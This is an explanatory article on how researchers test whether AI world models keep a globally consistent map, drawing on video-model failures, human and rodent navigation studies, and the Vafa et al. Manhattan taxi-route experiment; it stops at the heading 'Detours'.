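# Testing whether AI world models keep a globally consistent map of space and state

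## What global consistency means for a world model

A world model is a learned system that predicts the next observations or states of an environment, usually given an action. For example, it can take a picture of a hallway and the command "step forward" and produce a picture of the same hallway from one step further on. Developers want to use these models to create game worlds without building them by hand and to give robots a place to practice. Some agents already use them to try out plans before acting.

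A globally consistent world model makes predictions that fit together. If a hallway leads to a kitchen on one trip and to a garage on the next, though the house hasn't changed, the model's predictions don't describe a single house, however good each picture looks. Researchers test for this fault with methods from automata theory, robot mapping and the psychology of navigation.

### States, actions and rollouts

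The state of an environment is everything about it at a given moment, seen or unseen, that affects what can happen next. An observation is the part that reaches the model or the agent, such as a camera image or a line of text. An action is anything the agent does, such as taking a step, turning the camera or making a chess move. Different states can produce the same observation. For example, a locked door and an unlocked one look the same from across the room, and the agent can tell which it is only by trying the handle.

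Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey of 200 papers, write a world model as a mapping

T : S × A → Π(S)

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions and Π(S) the set of probability distributions over states. For a given state and action, in other words, the model assigns a probability to each possible next state. In practice few models receive the state itself. Most get a history of observations and actions, and have to recover from it whatever they need to know about the state.

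A rollout is a sequence that a model generates by feeding its own predictions back in. The model predicts one step, treats that prediction as a real observation, takes the next action and predicts again. Every prediction after the first therefore depends on the model's earlier output, and small errors can add up over a long rollout, which is called drift.

The two kinds of model that matter most here are sequence models and video world models. Sequence models predict the next symbol in a string, such as a move in a board game, a turn in a list of street directions, or a word. Their worlds are often small enough for a tester to write down every state and every legal move. Video world models generate a view frame by frame in response to camera moves or actions. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, draws on up to a minute of earlier frames to generate each new one, according to The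 Decoder. Wang and colleagues trace an older line of work, starting in 2018, in which the model compresses each observation into a compact code and predicts the next code instead of the next picture. Those models are used mainly in agents that plan.

### Four rooms around a courtyard

A single-storey house has four rooms around a square courtyard, one on each side. A visitor starts in the north room, next to a green sofa, and walks east with the courtyard on the right. At the corner, the visitor turns right and goes through a door into the east room. Repeating this takes the visitor to the south room and then the west room. The fourth right turn and door lead back to the north room and the green sofa.

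Now suppose a video world model generates a new, plausible room behind every door. The visitor walks through a kitchen, a study and a bedroom, then finds a dining room behind the fourth door. Each door frame grew at the right rate as the visitor approached, the lighting stayed consistent from room to room, and the furniture stayed put while it was in view. The dining room looks plausible too, but the layout of the house rules out a dining room in that position.

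The model has frame-to-frame plausibility, meaning that each step looks like a natural continuation of the steps just before it. This requires only that each step fit some possible world, which may be a different one each time. The model lacks global consistency, which requires that all of its predictions, over all routes and times, could come from a single world.

A sequence model can fail in the same way without any images. If the walk is written as a string of directions, "right, right, right, right", the legal moves at the end must be the same as at the start, because the walk ends where it started. A model that has learned only which directions tend to follow others may suggest a plausible next turn that leads into a wall.

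The fresh-room model fits a world made of an endless chain of rooms in which no door ever leads back. Geometry rules that world out, because on flat ground a path with four equal sides and four right-angled turns has to close. A verdict of "inconsistent" therefore always depends on something the tester knows about the environment, which is one reason so many tests use small invented worlds with known rules. A second route can also help, because if the visitor can see the south room through the courtyard windows before walking round to it, the room has to match that earlier view.

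A consistent world can still change over time. When the visitor returns to the north room, the clock should show a later time, and a cat may have left the sofa. The model can furnish an unopened room in any way, since no earlier prediction constrains it, but once it has shown the room, later predictions must be consistent with what it showed. The house does not have to match any real one. A model that renders every room identically would trivially pass the courtyard loop, so a useful test needs rooms that differ.

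This failure occurred in Oasis, a playable imitation of the game Minecraft that the companies Decart and Etched released in late 2024. In Oasis, a network generated each frame from the previous one. Willison (2024) noted that whenever players looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, the model lost their location and produced a new world. This probably happened because a frame of plain sky contains almost no information about the place underneath it, so the model had little to base the next landscape on.

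A longer memory postpones the problem. If the visitor spends 20 seconds in each room, the courtyard loop takes 80 seconds, and a model that uses only the last 60 seconds of frames has none of the north room when the visitor returns. Unless another part of the system has kept a record, the model can reproduce the green sofa only by luck.

Wang and colleagues list several symptoms that recur across the literature: objects that appear or vanish without cause, geometry that drifts over long rollouts, and identical actions that have different visible results at different times. They attribute these to current models learning the conditional distribution of visual patterns in their training data instead of the laws of the physical world. That explanation seems a little hasty for loops, where the camera returns to its starting point. Real footage of a loop through a house shows the same room at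 the start and the end, so a model that had learned the distribution perfectly, and was given the whole history, would show the same room too. The more plausible causes are truncated histories and imperfect learning, both of which are matters of degree.

### Why the usual video scores miss it

Developers usually grade generated video on image quality, smoothness and a statistic called Fréchet video distance (FVD). The fresh-room model could do well on all three.

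Image quality is the easiest to see. It concerns one frame at a time, and the dining room frame is good. A smoothness score compares only neighbouring frames. A rollout of 1,000 frames contains 499,500 pairs of frames, of which only 999 are neighbours, so the score misses the pair that reveals the inconsistency, which is the first view of the north room and the view behind the fourth door.

FVD takes more explaining. The evaluator collects a set of real clips and a set of generated ones, and passes both through a network called I3D, which other researchers had trained to recognise human actions. Each clip comes out as a list of numbers, its features. The evaluator then summarises each set by the mean μ and the covariance Σ of its features and computes

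FVD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

with subscript 1 for the real clips and 2 for the generated ones. Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term grows when the average clip differs between the sets and the second when the spread differs. Lower is better.

Even over short spans, FVD is poor at detecting inconsistency between frames. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) distorted real videos in two ways. Warping the images mildly gave an FVD of 317.10. Warping each frame slightly less, but differently from its neighbours, gave a lower (better) score of 310.52, even though the video visibly wobbled.

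Much of this comes from the choice of feature network. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) splits the distance into directions in feature space. It finds that with I3D features, directions related to appearance account for more of the flickering set's distance from real video than directions related to flicker. With VideoMAE-v2 features, the flicker directions account for more. Ge and colleagues had already shown that switching from I3D to VideoMAE-v2 makes FVD more sensitive to flicker.

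Better features probably wouldn't make FVD a reliable test of loops, though. Flicker occurs between neighbouring frames, so any clip that contains those frames includes it. But a clip of the visitor passing through one door includes no return to an earlier place, so the fresh-room model's clips can match real clips one for one. Longer clips would include the return, but FVD would still compare one set of clips with another. It doesn't take the camera's path as an input, so nothing in the formula specifies that the first and last views should show the same room. This conclusion is inferred from how the score works. Ge and colleagues tested distortions of frames, not returns to a place.

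### Where a test can look instead

The most direct evidence comes from a model's outputs. A tester picks a route with a known answer, such as the courtyard loop, and checks whether the model's prediction matches. For video, the tester stages a revisit, which is a return to a place or thing that the model showed earlier. One clear contradiction establishes that the model is inconsistent somewhere. Success proves less, because a tester can try only a finite number of routes and the model may fail on the next one.

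In most cases, a tester can see only the pictures a world model produces and can't read its state directly. A conventional game engine stores the position of every object and whether each door is locked, and a programmer can read those values out. But when Wang and colleagues audited 163 papers that implement a world model, they found only 6 with an interface through which a user can query the state of entities or physical parameters while the model runs.

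Researchers with access to the network can train a probe, a small classifier or regression, to read a quantity such as the visitor's position from the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model might not use it. To find out, they edit the activations and see whether the predictions change as expected, which is called a causal intervention. If editing "north room" into "east room" makes the model draw the east room's doors, the model is using the map at least partly. A network may also hold a decent map and still draw the wrong room, because of a fault in the part that turns the map into pixels.

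Closed-loop evaluation scores a model by how well an agent does when it acts on the model's predictions, so it measures how much inconsistency hurts the agent's performance. An agent that only has to reach the next door may do perfectly well with the fresh-room model, but one that has to fetch something from the north room will not. A good score is therefore evidence that the model works only for tasks like the ones in the test.

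### What developers say of Genie 4 and Atlas

Google DeepMind launched Genie 4, its latest video world model, on 27 October 2026. Users move through a scene with keyboard and mouse and edit it by typing, for instance to add a character or change the weather. In the limitations section of the product page, *Genie 4*, the company warns that visual details and object permanence (the continued existence of things out of view) "can shift or drift over time". It says this becomes more noticeable in longer runs, after several complex edits, or when the user navigates through a scene. The courtyard test requires such navigation. Genie 4 supports only around a minute of continuous interaction, so at 15 seconds a room the visitor would complete one circuit.

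Google DeepMind says its Gemini models' reasoning helps keep a simulation coherent, but some faults are visible even in its own demonstrations, which it shortened for display. Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, collected reports from viewers on the forum Hacker News that a castle tower changed from square to round within about eleven seconds, a second castle appeared as the camera moved, and a motorcyclist acquired a helmet. These are anecdotes about selected clips and give no failure rate. Popular AI also rightly notes that they don't show that the model lacks an internal spatial representation.

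Claims about how long a world "stays consistent" deserve some caution, because they are hard to compare without an agreed test. The Decoder reported "multiple minutes" for Genie 3 in 2025. TechSpot, covering a later talk by Google, reported a few seconds for the initial release and around a minute for the improved version.

World Labs, the company founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, makes a stronger claim for its model, Atlas. According to the company's September announcement, *Atlas* (2026), the model generates new views while "staying consistent in 3D with everything it has seen", however often the user changes the camera path. The company supports this with example videos of several paths through one scene. The mechanism at least suits the task, because Atlas attaches each image to a position in three-dimensional space and generates new views from that collection, which World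 Labs calls a spatial context. A view of the green sofa would be stored at the north room's coordinates and be available when the camera returned, no matter how much time had passed.

Rooms that nobody has photographed are a harder case, because Atlas has to make them up. World Labs says "the more it sees, the less it imagines". Its *Frameboy* (2026), a November demo, lets users steer the camera live at up to 15 frames a second. For some scenes, Atlas generated further viewpoints from a single image, and these went into the spatial context for users to explore. The invented rooms were therefore partly fixed before users entered them.

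Huxiu's *李飞飞World Labs发布Atlas* (2026) reports that World Labs classifies Atlas as a "simulator", a system that maintains a complete and measurable spatial state, rather than a "renderer" that only produces pictures. Atlas can output depth and explicit 3D geometry, so a user can measure the distance between a table and a wall. But the state as defined above includes more than geometry. A stored view records what the north room looked like from one spot at one time. If the visitor has since moved the sofa or locked the door, the model needs to keep track of that too.

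## How maps in animal and human minds are tested

Psychologists have no readable record of what an animal knows about a place, so for more than 75 years they have had to work it out from where the animal goes. AI world models rarely come with a readable record of their state either, and several tests of them adapt the psychologists' methods.

### Shortcuts, detours and pointing

The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" in 1948. *Non Euclidean navigation* (Warren, 2019), a review of the evidence since then, reports that Tolman contrasted a "strip map", essentially one route to a goal, with a "comprehensive map" of an area's paths and places. Researchers now use "cognitive map" for something like the comprehensive map, an internal representation of how places or states relate, which supports new routes and inferences.

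Success on a familiar route is weak evidence of such a map. A visitor to the courtyard house who always walks clockwise needs only one rule, "turn right and go through the door". The rule works every time, even if the visitor does not know that the south room lies across the courtyard from the north room.

Psychologists therefore change the task so that the rule stops working. In a detour test, they might lock the door to the east room, so the visitor has to reach the south room through the west room. In a shortcut test, they let the visitor cut straight across the courtyard. In a pointing test, the visitor stands in the north room with the curtains drawn and points towards the south room. The visitor only needs to know which rooms connect to take the detour, but also needs some knowledge of distances and angles to take the shortcut or point.

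In the best-known early shortcut test, in 1946, Tolman and colleagues trained rats to reach a food box by a roundabout path, then blocked the path and offered 12 alleys that fanned out from it. Thirty-six percent of the rats chose the alley that led most directly to the food, compared with about 8% expected by chance. But as Warren points out, a lamp marked the food box throughout the experiment, so the rats could have just headed for the light.

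People use visible markers in the same way. Warren's review describes a 2005 virtual-reality experiment in which participants learned the way from a home position to a red pole and to a blue pole, then tried to walk straight from one pole to the other. On bare ground, they missed by 47% of the distance between the poles. Scattering coloured poles across the landscape cut the error to 11%, and placing a cluster of poles around the target cut it to 3%. When the experimenters secretly shifted the cluster by 9°, participants followed it. An accurate shortcut may therefore show only that the walker can recognise something near the goal.

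Detours give clearer results. Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, let people explore a virtual hedge maze for ten minutes and learn the positions of eight objects. They then asked them to take the shortest route from one object to another, and blocked that route on 40% of trials. People completed just over half the trials in time. On 90% of the successful detours, they took a path between the two objects that they had never travelled while exploring, so they can't have been replaying a memorised route. They also knew something about length, because when two routes passed through the same number of junctions, they took the shorter one on 63% of successful trials and a longer one on 22%. Researchers now block routes in a similar way to test transformers, the networks behind most language models.

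Pointing is noisier. In Warren's review, typical errors range from 20° to 100°, and one person's repeated estimates commonly spread by 24° to 45°. Someone with a consistent but imprecise map could also make large errors, so to show that a person lacks a consistent map, a tester needs to find errors that no single map could produce.

### Place cells and grid cells

In rodents, researchers can also record from the neurons that seem to carry the map. A place cell, in a brain region called the hippocampus, fires mostly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. A grid cell, in the neighbouring medial entorhinal cortex, fires at many locations that form a regular lattice of triangles.

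Grid cells come in groups. The cells in a group have lattices with the same spacing and orientation but shifted relative to one another, so the set of active cells changes as the animal moves. This happens even in the dark, because the cells use signals about the animal's own movement, a process known as path integration. *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells* describes how, as a result, the same cells in a group become active when the animal returns to a location, whatever path it took, which is the property the courtyard test checks for.

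The lattice of grid cell firing breaks up in some environments. In 2009, Derdikman and colleagues recorded grid cells while rats explored an open field, then a hairpin maze (parallel corridors with a U-turn at each end) set up in the same space, then the open field again. According to *Grid Cells, Place Cells, and Geodesic Generalization for Spatial Reinforcement Learning*, firing in the maze followed the corridors, did not cross the walls, and was similar in alternate corridors. A cell that fired halfway along the first corridor would tend to fire halfway along the third and fifth too. The rat runs those corridors in the same direction, so they are very similar from the inside.

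Fragmented grid-cell activity doesn't prove that the rat has a separate small map for each corridor and switches between them at the turns. *Probabilistic Learning by Rodent Grid Cells* describes a computer model that learns only one map and has no mechanism for switching, yet the activity of its simulated grid cells also fragmented. The similarity between corridors in the model correlated with that in rats at 0.92 for eastward travel through the maze and 0.95 for westward travel. *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, a later review, still concludes that the map is fragmented, partly because place fields (the areas where place cells fire) generally did not continue on the far side of a wall after rats gained access to both sides.

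### Learning to separate places that look alike

Two identical rooms are a harder test than one distinctive room, because only the route taken distinguishes them. Place cells often fail to tell such rooms apart. In *Place Field Repetition and Purely Local Remapping in a Multicompartment Environment*, Spiers, Hayman and colleagues (2013) found that place cells repeated their firing fields across compartments that looked the same.

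Carpenter, Manson and colleagues (2015), in *Grid Cells Form a Global Representation of Connected Environments*, tested whether grid cells form a more globally consistent map with practice. The researchers recorded 85 grid cells as eight rats foraged in two near-identical boxes, each 90 cm square, connected by a corridor. The rats had up to 20 sessions, at most one a day, each with two 40-minute trials. Between trials the researchers swapped the boxes and rotated the floor so that the rats couldn't identify a room by a scratch or a smell.

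The test compared each cell's firing with two ideal patterns. In the local pattern, the lattice of firing locations sits in the same position relative to the walls of each box, so the second box repeats the pattern of the first. In the global pattern, a single lattice runs through both boxes, so its position in the first determines its position in the second. The two patterns coincide if the distance between the boxes is a whole number of lattice steps, so a cell can fit both.

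In early sessions the cells mostly repeated the local pattern. As the rats gained experience, the local fit fell (a correlation of −0.59 with session number) and the global fit rose (0.42). For comparison, the researchers generated 1,000 lattices for each recording, with random shifts between the boxes. Only the local pattern fit better than these lattices in the first five sessions, and only the global pattern did in the last five. The global pattern was also more accurate near the corridor, where a rat has had less distance to accumulate path-integration errors.

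The researchers could rarely follow one cell for the whole period, although a single group of cells in one rat made the same shift. The rats only had to forage, so the experiment doesn't establish that the global pattern helped them find their way. But the length of the experiment mattered, because anyone who had stopped after five sessions would have concluded that grid cells can't tell these rooms apart.

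Places can also differ in ways other than location. Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025), in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, trained 11 mice to run along a virtual corridor for water. A visual cue near the start indicated whether the water would come at a near or a far reward zone. After the cue, both versions of the corridor looked identical, so the mouse had to remember which one it was in, a hidden state like whether a door is locked.

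The researchers imaged thousands of hippocampal neurons in each mouse over several weeks. At first, the neurons responded similarly to all the plain grey stretches of corridor. Typically, the responses to grey stretches at different points in the corridor became distinct early. Responses to the two versions of the corridor then began to differ in the stretch just before the far reward zone, and finally in the stretch just before the near one. By the end, the activity patterns were nearly orthogonal, meaning they had almost nothing in common.

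At the beginning and end of the corridor, however, activity stayed similar across versions in most mice. This is correct because a mouse that has collected its reward can't know which version comes next, and two situations with the same possible futures don't need separate states. The mice could also reuse what they had learned. Three of them needed about 147 trials to learn each new pair of cues, compared with 483 for the original pair.

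Sun and colleagues then trained artificial models on the same sequences of sights. Only one, a clone-structured causal graph, consistently reproduced both the final separation and the order in which it appeared. This graph is a type of hidden Markov model, which infers unobserved states from a sequence of observations. It keeps many copies, or clones, of each observation and learns which clone tends to follow which, so "grey wall after the near cue" and "grey wall after the far cue" can become different states. Some recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step, reached similar final representations, but the separation appeared in a different order.

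Transformers and LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, predicted the next sight accurately without separating their representations in this way, unless the researchers explicitly trained them to. Sun and colleagues explain that accurate prediction requires separation only in the part of a network's activity that the output uses, so a lack of separation elsewhere does not mean the network failed to track the hidden state. Resemblance to a mouse's hippocampus is evidence about how animals learn, but it is a poor test of whether a network tracks which corridor it is in.

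### Memories that fit no flat map

On flat ground, the angles of a triangle add up to 180°. In 1983, Moar and Bower reported that the angles people remember between streets can break this rule, because people tend to remember junctions as closer to right angles than they are. If three streets form a triangle with 60° angles and someone remembers each angle as 75°, the total is 225°, which is impossible for a flat triangle.

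Moar, Hamer and Woods (1983), in *The Role of Grid Schemata in Memory for Large-scale Environments*, found the same bias towards right angles when students at Bucknell University drew their campus from memory. Final-year students included more buildings and paths than first-year students, but their maps were no less distorted. A drawing can't reveal the triangle problem, though, because angles drawn on a flat sheet of paper always fit together. The inconsistency appears only when people judge each angle separately.

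A more general check uses the rules that any measure of distance has to obey. Writing d(A, B) for the distance from A to B:

- d(A, A) = 0, and d(A, B) > 0 if A and B are different places
- d(A, B) = d(B, A)
- d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C)

People's distance estimates break the second rule. Their estimate of the distance between a landmark and an ordinary place depends on which of the two they start from. Some researchers attribute this to how people retrieve the memory rather than to the memory itself.

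Warren, Rothman and colleagues (2017), in *Wormholes in virtual space*, taught people a virtual hedge maze 11 metres across, with eight objects around a home position. One version could not be drawn accurately on a flat map because it contained two invisible "wormholes", which moved the walker 6 or 10 metres through the maze and turned the view by 90° without any visible jump. The links in this version were perfectly consistent, since each corridor led to the same place every time, but the distances and angles were not.

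The wormhole maze was not noticeably harder to learn than an ordinary maze, though it should have been if people build a metric map, one that gives every place a position in a single coordinate system. The 20 people in the wormhole group needed an average of 1.77 practice trials per object, and the 19 in the ordinary maze needed 1.61. The wormhole group also made good use of the wormholes. Their routes between objects near wormholes averaged 6.4 metres, compared with 12.3 metres in the ordinary maze.

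In the shortcut test, the maze vanished and participants walked straight towards where they remembered an object to be. For objects near the wormholes, people from the ordinary maze were off by 4° on average, while people from the wormhole maze were off by 37° in the direction the wormhole would have taken them. Complete reliance on the wormhole would have given 45°. A blurry but consistent map would scatter errors to both sides, so blur can't explain this bias. In a second experiment, with 11 people, the remembered directions of neighbouring objects swapped order in 66% of cases. Only one participant across both experiments reported noticing anything odd.

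Warren and colleagues conclude that people rely on a cognitive graph: a set of places and the links between them, with a rough length for each link and a rough angle for each junction. The graph has no overall coordinate system. It would fit on a flat map only if the lengths and turns around every loop led back to the starting point, and nothing in the graph ensures that they do. The researchers suspect that familiar landmarks hide this problem. A walker who comes out of a wormhole and recognises the cactus takes "at the cactus" as the new position and doesn't notice the discrepancy.

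### Replies from defenders of metric maps

Widdowson and Wang (2022), in *Human spatial learning strategies in wormhole virtual environments*, object that nobody knows what a metric map of a wormhole maze would look like. A person might distort some angles until everything fits, which could produce a map that is wrong but fully consistent. They give an example in which such a map swaps the order of objects, as Warren and colleagues observed. They also show that a programmer can lay out the same maze on paper in several ways. A walker couldn't tell these layouts apart, but they give different "correct" shortcuts.

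This objection has some weight, because the same errors could come from a consistent map in which the angle at home is much too small. Suppose two objects are equally far from home, with a right angle between the paths to them. A correct shortcut from either object makes a 45° angle with the path home. People who miss by 37° at both ends set off at about 82° instead. A flat triangle can have two 82° angles if the angle at home is 16°. It then has two long sides and one short side, which is roughly what someone who used the wormhole would have experienced. However, participants would have to have remembered a right angle as 16° despite repeatedly walking from home to these objects. Warren and colleagues accept that some distorted map is theoretically possible but consider it unlikely.

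Widdowson and Wang asked 29 people to draw impossible four-sided corridors. Some kept the lengths and changed the angles, while others kept the angles and changed the lengths. People tended to make the same choice in different mazes. Because the task required a flat drawing, it shows what kind of map people would make, not whether they already had one.

A later experiment, which Warren's review describes as unpublished work with Strickrodt and others, is harder to explain with a metric map. People learned a loop of seven objects in which a hidden jump closed a gap, then pointed to the objects in clockwise or anticlockwise order. Their errors grew to the left in clockwise order and to the right in anticlockwise order. A single map, even a distorted one, should give the same direction to an object regardless of the order of the questions. Adding up remembered links one by one would produce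 this pattern, although the errors stopped growing at the fourth object.

*Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments* (McAvan and McNamara, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for metric maps. In the study, 64 people explored two virtual rooms off a shared hallway. For half of them, the rooms overlapped by a metre, so their combined length was greater than that of the space containing them, but nobody noticed. When these participants placed the objects on a blank plan, they put each room's objects in a nearly square arrangement (a width-to-height ratio of 0.95), although the arrangement they had walked through was oblong (1.31). They could have drawn two oblong rooms side by side on a flat plan. Instead, they seem to have shrunk the rooms to fit the space available, which suggests that they reconciled separate measurements into one layout.

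The pointing data are less clear. For some questions, the overlap reversed the correct direction, so people relying entirely on an ordinary, non-overlapping map should have been wrong by about 180°. Their average error was 82°, which suggests they probably didn't rely only on a single map of that kind.

The two camps may also be studying different situations. Warren and colleagues limit their claim to places that people see one at a time and connect by walking, whereas McAvan and McNamara's participants could see a whole room at once. Peer, Brunec and colleagues propose in *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs* that the same person may have both maps and graphs and use either one depending on the environment and the task. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far, though it makes the theory harder to refute.

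### How much consistency to ask of a world model

The links must at least be consistent, because neither a map nor a graph can describe an unchanged house whose doors lead to different rooms on different trips. They must connect states, as they came to do in Sun and colleagues' mice, and not just views that look alike. They must also combine into routes, so correct answers about single pairs of places, which some language model tests ask for, are not enough.

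Consistent distances and angles are a stricter requirement, and whether it applies depends on the environment. It doesn't apply to a model of chess moves, which has no street angles to represent. A video world model shows distances and angles in every frame, so if it presents an ordinary house, the rooms should fit on a floor plan. A game designer might want a wormhole, but the model should then show it on every visit.

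People can navigate without a globally consistent map. They set off in roughly the right direction and correct themselves when they spot a landmark, which works because real landmarks stay where they are, however badly people remember the layout. The same relaxed standard doesn't automatically suit world models, because a model also generates the landmarks, and a fault in its layout can move them. A robot that plans a few steps with a world model and then looks at its real surroundings again can correct itself much as people do, so it can tolerate more inconsistency than one that plans a long route entirely inside the model.

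## Testing a sequence model against a known set of rules

The rules of chess and the street map of Manhattan can be written down in full, so a tester can check directly whether a sequence model links the right states. Each chess move or street direction the model predicts is either legal or illegal. It is harder to choose predictions to test that depend on the state.

### States as sets of possible futures

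A finite automaton is a finite set of states with fixed rules for which moves are legal in each state and where they lead. The courtyard house can be treated as an automaton with four states, one per room, and three moves. "On" takes the visitor clockwise to the next room, and "back" takes the visitor anticlockwise. "Sit" means sitting on the green sofa, so it is legal only in the north room and leaves the visitor there.

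Starting from the north room, "on" leads to the east room and "on, on" leads to the south room. Both rooms allow "on" and "back" but not "sit", so telling them apart takes two moves. "Back, sit" is legal from the east room but not from the south room, because "back" then leads to the east room, which has no sofa. In contrast, "on" and "back, back, back" both end in the east room, so the same continuations are legal after both.

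The mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that, in the smallest automaton that fits a set of rules, two histories reach the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. A tester can therefore look for states in a model's predictions without examining its internals.

This definition ignores differences that never affect which moves are legal. Without the sofa, "on" and "back" would always be legal in all four rooms, so the rooms would count as one state. A test based on legal moves can catch a model confusing two places only if the confusion eventually makes it misjudge whether a move is legal.

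### Why legal next moves are weak evidence

An obvious test is to give a model part of a sequence and check whether its most likely next move is legal. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that a model has recovered the whole automaton if, after every possible history, it allows every legal next move and no illegal one. But they explain that a model can come very close to this standard on single moves without having learned anything about the state, so a good score on the test can mean very little.

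One example is a variant of the game Connect-4. Players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is already full. The state is the number of discs in each column. Suppose a model ignores the game and gives each column a probability of 1/7. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, then (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of possible boards have no full column. On those boards, any column the model picks is legal.

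Longer continuations can reveal gaps in what a model has learned, but only if the tester picks the right ones. Vafa and colleagues show two boards with the same legal next moves. The shortest continuation that is legal on only one of them has four moves. About 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves are legal on both, so testing those would not show whether the model distinguishes the boards.

### Compression and distinction

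Vafa and colleagues therefore test models on the continuations that distinguish one state from another. Let L_W(q) be the set of continuations that the rules allow from state q, and let L_m(s) be the set that the model accepts after history s. A trained network gives almost every move some probability, so they count a continuation as accepted only if the model gives each move in it a probability above a threshold ε, usually 0.01.

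The boundary B_W(q₁, q₂) contains the continuations that are legal from q₁ and become illegal from q₂ only at their last move. The model's own boundary, B_m(s₁, s₂), is the same thing with "accepted after s₁" and "accepted after s₂" in place of legality. Two scores compare the boundaries:

recall = |B_W(q₁, q₂) ∩ (L_m(s₁) ∖ L_m(s₂))| / |B_W(q₁, q₂)|

precision = |B_m(s₁, s₂) ∩ (L_W(q₁) ∖ L_W(q₂))| / |B_m(s₁, s₂)|

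The bars give the number of members in a set, ∩ means "in both sets", and ∖ means "in the first set but not the second". Recall is the share of the states' real differences that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

A version of the game with two columns (A and B) that hold two discs each is small enough to work through by hand.

| Moves so far | Discs in A and B | Legal continuations |
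|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 and 1 | A, B, AB, BA |
| BA | 1 and 1 | A, B, AB, BA |
| AA | 2 and 0 | B, BB |

The compression test uses two histories that reach the same state, such as AB and BA. Suppose that after AB the model gives each column a probability of 0.5, but after BA it gives A 0.995 and B 0.005. With a threshold of 0.01, the model accepts B after AB and rejects it after BA. The same moves are legal after both histories, so precision is 0 for this pair, even though the model's most probable move is legal both times. A pair scores 0 if the model makes even one false distinction between the histories, and 1 if it makes none.

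The distinction test uses histories that reach different states, such as AB and AA. The true boundary between these two is {A, BA}. The continuation AB is excluded because its first move, A, already separates the two boards. Suppose the model accepts the right continuations after AB, but after AA it accepts the illegal BA along with the legal B and BB. The model's boundary is then {A}, which contains one of the two true differences and no false ones, so recall is 1/2 and precision is 1.

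Each test catches failures that the other misses. The model that gives every column the same probability accepts every continuation after every history, so it never distinguishes one history from another. It therefore gets a perfect compression score but a distinction recall of 0.

Real environments have too many continuations to list, so for the compression test, Vafa and colleagues sample 30 from the model after one history and check whether it also accepts them after the other. A single rejection means the model fails on that pair of histories. More samples could only reveal more failures, so the published compression scores are upper bounds.

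### Taxi rides through Manhattan

The main experiment of Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer could learn a city's street map from directions alone. They took records of New York taxi rides from early 2014 and matched each pickup and drop-off in Manhattan to the nearest of 4,580 intersections, connected by 9,846 street links. The records contain only the two ends of each ride, so the researchers had to fill in the routes. They did this in two ways and also built a third training set that didn't use the rides at all:

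- *Shortest paths:* the shortest route for each ride, giving 2.9 million sequences.
- *Noisy shortest paths:* the shortest routes after randomly lengthening the streets, as traffic might, giving 31 million sequences.
- *Random walks:* random turns from random starting points, giving 91 million sequences.

Each sequence names the origin and destination, lists the turns as compass directions such as "N" or "SW", and finishes with an end marker. The end marker is legal only at the destination, so a state consists of the current intersection and the destination, which gives about 21 million states. The researchers trained transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to predict the next item. The best model for shortest paths had 89 million parameters, and the other two had 1.5 billion.

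The models gave good directions. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of intersections were valid, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-paths model were the shortest possible. The new tests gave a very different picture:

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
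| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A perfect map would score 1.00 on every measure. No model's next-turn score was quite perfect before rounding. The models trained on sensible routes did badly on everything except the next turn. The random-walks model separated different states almost perfectly, but for half of the states it treated two routes to the same state as if they led to different places.

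The random-walks model's compression score of 0.50 depends heavily on the threshold. In a smaller set of trials, Vafa and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.1 cut the score to 0.16, while a threshold of 0.0001 raised it to 0.79, with distinction precision at 1.00 and recall at 0.97. At one in a million, compression reached 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11, because the model then accepted nearly everything. No threshold gives a perfect result, so the researchers say their conclusion is stable. But a model that scores 0.79, 1.00 and 0.97 seems much closer to the right map than the 0.50 score suggests. The two models trained on shortest paths had no comparably good threshold, since their distinction recall never exceeded 0.34.

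Compression also depends on the length of the continuations. The random-walks model's compression was 100% on single-turn continuations. Thirty continuations of 50 turns each involve 1,500 probabilities, and the pair fails if any one of them falls below the threshold. If each legal turn independently had a 1 in 2,000 chance of falling below it, about half of all pairs would fail. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later found in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) that compression fell as continuations got longer, even though the network contained an accurate street map.

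### Drawing the map from the model's routes

To make the errors visible, Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes implied. They generated routes for 6,400 random pairs of intersections and traced each one on a blank plan of Manhattan's intersections. Where a turn was legal, their program drew the real street. Where a turn was illegal, it added the invented street that would make as many of the following turns as possible legal. They limited invented streets to half a mile and each intersection to four outgoing streets.

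The map for the random-walks model has streets labelled north-west that head east, and many streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. The program couldn't fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes onto the map.

About 20% of the model's routes for these pairs were invalid, so a model with a good map and occasional random errors might look just as bad. To check this, the researchers changed a random turn in 20% of a set of valid routes. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one. This control rules out errors scattered evenly along the routes, but not a model that has a good map and sometimes tracks its position on it incorrectly. Such a model would give a run of directions that fit some other part of the city, and the program would have to add long, nonexistent streets to account for them.

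### Detours

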